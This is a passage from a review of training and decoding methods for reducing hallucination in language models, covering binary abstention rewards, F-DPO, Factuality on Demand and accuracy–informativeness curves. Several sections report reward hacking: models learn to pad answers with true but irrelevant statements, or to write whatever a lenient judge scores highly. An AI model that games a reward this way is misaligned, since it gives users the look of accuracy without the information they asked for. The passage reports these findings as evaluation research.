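When the trained model was allowed to decline short questions, it also withheld far more wrong answers than right ones. Calculated from the published percentages, right answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, fell from about 20 to 18 per 100 questions, and wrong ones from 71 to 27. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where right answers fell from about 49 to 44 and wrong ones from 50 to 28. When the model had to answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training hadn't removed its ability to give the right answers it withheld.

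### What the reader may lose

The biographies can become less informative even if the number of correct claims stays the same. If a model replaces "He was born in Versailles" with "He was French", the count doesn't change but the reader learns less. The count also gives a minor award as much weight as the reason the person is famous.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *From Refuse to Richness* with a checklist of points that each answer should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B with a stricter reward, which an answer earned only if the evidence supported every factual sentence. The average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the average coverage score fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Most of the fall in coverage comes from biographies written from memory. Every trained version scored close to zero on these, even one rewarded only for coverage, so those scores may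 reflect some other problem. The results are easier to trust for questions with a supplied document, where the share of fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81% but coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

The strict reward also roughly halved the model's win rate in creative writing, from 20.8% to 10.8%, as judged by GPT-4.1. A mixed reward, which gave credit for support, coverage and general preference, raised the win rate to 29.2% and average coverage to 0.499. But it raised the average share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to only 27.3%, whereas the strict reward raised it to 41.2%. Chen and colleagues' reward penalises only contradictions, so it may reduce coverage less, but they didn't measure it.

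They did measure general quality on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9%, and the unadjusted rate from 59.4% to 59.3%. A test of this size has a margin of error of a few points, so a small loss is still possible. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used a classifier that identified only 253 of the 805 instructions as requests for facts, so the win rate is also weak evidence about the answers that the training changed most.

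Across ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, the average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2. The largest drop was two points, on a test of following precise instructions. However, the researchers stopped training if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of these tests, so new tests might show a larger loss.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of claims that the evidence supported, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 42.2%, partly because the model learned to write true but irrelevant or very general statements. When they rewarded general quality, as scored by a language model, the average hallucination rate in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. A judge that overlooks factual errors can therefore do more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns to write what the judge scores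 highly.

### Correcting preference pairs

Ordinary preference training can have the same effect. Developers collect pairs of answers, and a person or a model marks the better answer in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. If people prefer the long Suez answer with the false date to the short correct one, DPO makes the model more likely to write the false date.

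Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found signs of this on AlpacaEval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factuality, so an answer with a single wrong date could easily pass. Ordinary DPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's hallucination rate from 0.110 to 0.150. The rate also rose for five of the six other models, mostly by less than one percentage point.

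Their method, F-DPO, starts by having GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, a program swaps them. Training then gives extra weight to pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual:

margin = ln [P(preferred) / P(other)] in the new model − ln [P(preferred) / P(other)] in the original model

loss = −ln σ(β × (margin − λ × d))

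Training lowers the loss by widening the margin. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the margin. The value of d is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise. Pairs with equally factual answers therefore work as in ordinary DPO, and the model still learns style and helpfulness from them.

The researchers set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, a pair in ordinary DPO has less than 1% of its maximum influence on training once the margin reaches 50. With λ at 100, the pair still has more than 99% at the same margin, so training keeps pushing the model towards the factual answer.

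On the researchers' own test questions, F-DPO made all seven models more helpful and lowered the hallucination rate of six. Qwen3-8B's rate fell most, from 0.424 to 0.084. The results were weaker on AlpacaEval, where four models had lower rates than the original models and three had higher ones. Llama-3.2-1B's rate fell from 0.110 to 0.090.

Qwen3-8B became slightly worse on AlpacaEval in both helpfulness and hallucination. Its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as a trade-off for the model's large reduction in hallucination, but they measured that reduction on their own questions.

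GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and also produced both the factuality and helpfulness scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. Its labelling instructions also count vague answers and missing facts as hallucinations. In one of the paper's examples, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request for help breaking encryption, and 9 to an answer that refused. The judge's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such biases. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a related method, added a second scorer because its first had helped to build the training data.

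### Letting the user choose the accuracy

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to write biographies at an accuracy level that the user states in the prompt, such as 90%. They built the training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into separate facts.
2. For each fact, a program asks the model whether it is true and records the probability of "True" as the model's confidence.
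3. The program removes the least confident facts until the share of correct ones reaches the target.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

Suppose a biography makes five claims, and the two with the lowest confidence are false. Removing one of these raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, and removing both raises it to 100%. By training on these versions of the biography, the model learns which details to drop as the target accuracy rises.

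The trained model still missed its target most of the time. The table gives the share of 183 test biographies that reached it.

| Accuracy requested | Original model, no request | Original model, request in prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

A user who wants a biography to be at least 90% accurate would do better to ask for 100%, because an entirely correct biography also meets the 90% target. Asking for 100% meets that target at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% when asking for 90%. The requested percentage therefore gives rough control over accuracy but does not guarantee it.

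### The accuracy–informativeness curve

Gong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of facts in an answer. Each setting of a method gives one point, and the points form a curve. This invented example shows the average number of facts that three methods provide at the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 13 |
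| 90% | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Method A is better than method B because it gives more information at any accuracy a user might choose. Whether A or C is better depends on the accuracy the user needs. C is better for someone who accepts 70% accuracy, and A is better for someone who needs 80% or more.

The curve helps testers avoid a common mistake. If they tested A only at 90% accuracy and B only at 70%, A would look more accurate and B more informative, and they might conclude that the two involve different trade-offs when A is simply better. Similarly, a method that raises accuracy from 70% to 90% but reduces the number of facts may only have moved the original model along its curve, which a stricter prompt alone might do.

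Gong and colleagues report that their trained model generally gives more facts at a given accuracy than the original model with the request in its prompt, though they acknowledge the gap is not large. They define informativeness in two ways: as the total number of facts, true or false, and as the number of supported facts divided by the answer's length. The total is a fair measure when accuracy is equal, because more facts then means more correct ones, but dividing by length could change the ranking. No judge scored the general quality of the biographies, so a list of disconnected facts could score as well as a readable account.

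The binary reward gives only one point on such a curve, and retraining may not reliably produce others. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained five versions of a model with different rewards for abstaining. When abstaining earned the same −1 as a wrong answer, the model attempted nearly every question. Raising the reward to −0.9 made it decline far more often, but further increases barely changed its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow a stated confidence target, as Gong and colleagues do for accuracy. An operator can also trace a curve without training, by changing the temperature or the strength of a contrast during decoding.

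### Choosing between training and decoding

Of the three training methods, the binary reward offers the best trade-off between reducing hallucination and keeping response quality. Its result on PopQA is more convincing than most results for decoding without a supplied passage. In Sun's test, most of the false answers that contrastive decoding removed were uninformative. Still, the two tests used different models and questions, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the binary reward with a decoding method. None of the three training papers reports a multi-turn test such as MT-Bench.

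Independent tests are also worth waiting for, because Amatya and colleagues tested five other training methods and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all five versions in the same way, none was substantially more accurate than the original model. For one method, FLAME, the original researchers had reported a 51.2% win rate against ordinary preference training as evidence that it improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues measured 37.7%, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

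Another method rewarded true claims whether or not they were relevant. When prompted for a biography of an unfamiliar garden designer, the model generated a disclaimer that it lacked information about the person, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. The binary reward gives no extra credit for such padding. Amatya and colleagues' results show that a gain reported by a method's own developers is weak evidence that others will get it too. The results don't rule out the methods, since Amatya and colleagues ran each one only once, often with much less training than the original.

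| Method | Work before use | Access needed | Time per token | Judge of general quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Choosing a range of layers on sample questions | Predictions from inner layers | 1–8% longer | GPT-4 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Choosing two contrast strengths | Token probabilities | 3.1 times as long | None |
| Binary reward | Reinforcement learning with web evidence | Model weights | Unchanged | GPT-4.1 |
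| F-DPO | Training on about 45,000 labelled pairs | Model weights | Unchanged | GPT-4o-mini |
| Factuality on Demand | Training on 3,302 examples | Model weights | Unchanged | None |

Training takes more compute at the start but adds nothing to the time per token afterwards. Amatya and colleagues used about 140 GPU hours to train five versions of the 8B model, an average of 28 each. A decoding method that takes 3.1 times as long adds 2.1 GPU hours to every hour of ordinary use, so after about 13 hours of ordinary use it would have added more GPU time than training one version took. DoLa, which takes 8% longer, would need 350 hours to reach the same total. These figures leave out data preparation and model testing, and full-length training can take far more compute. For the binary reward, the checking model alone ran on eight high-end GPUs.

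An operator without the weights can't use these training methods, but may still be able to add web search or ask the model to reason before answering. An operator with the weights can choose between training and decoding. A decoding method is easier to reverse because the operator can switch it off for any request. Training changes the model's responses to every request, including creative ones, where Wang and colleagues found the largest losses, but an operator who keeps the original weights can go back to them. Amatya and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights instead of changing the whole model, and an operator could load such an add-on only for factual requests.
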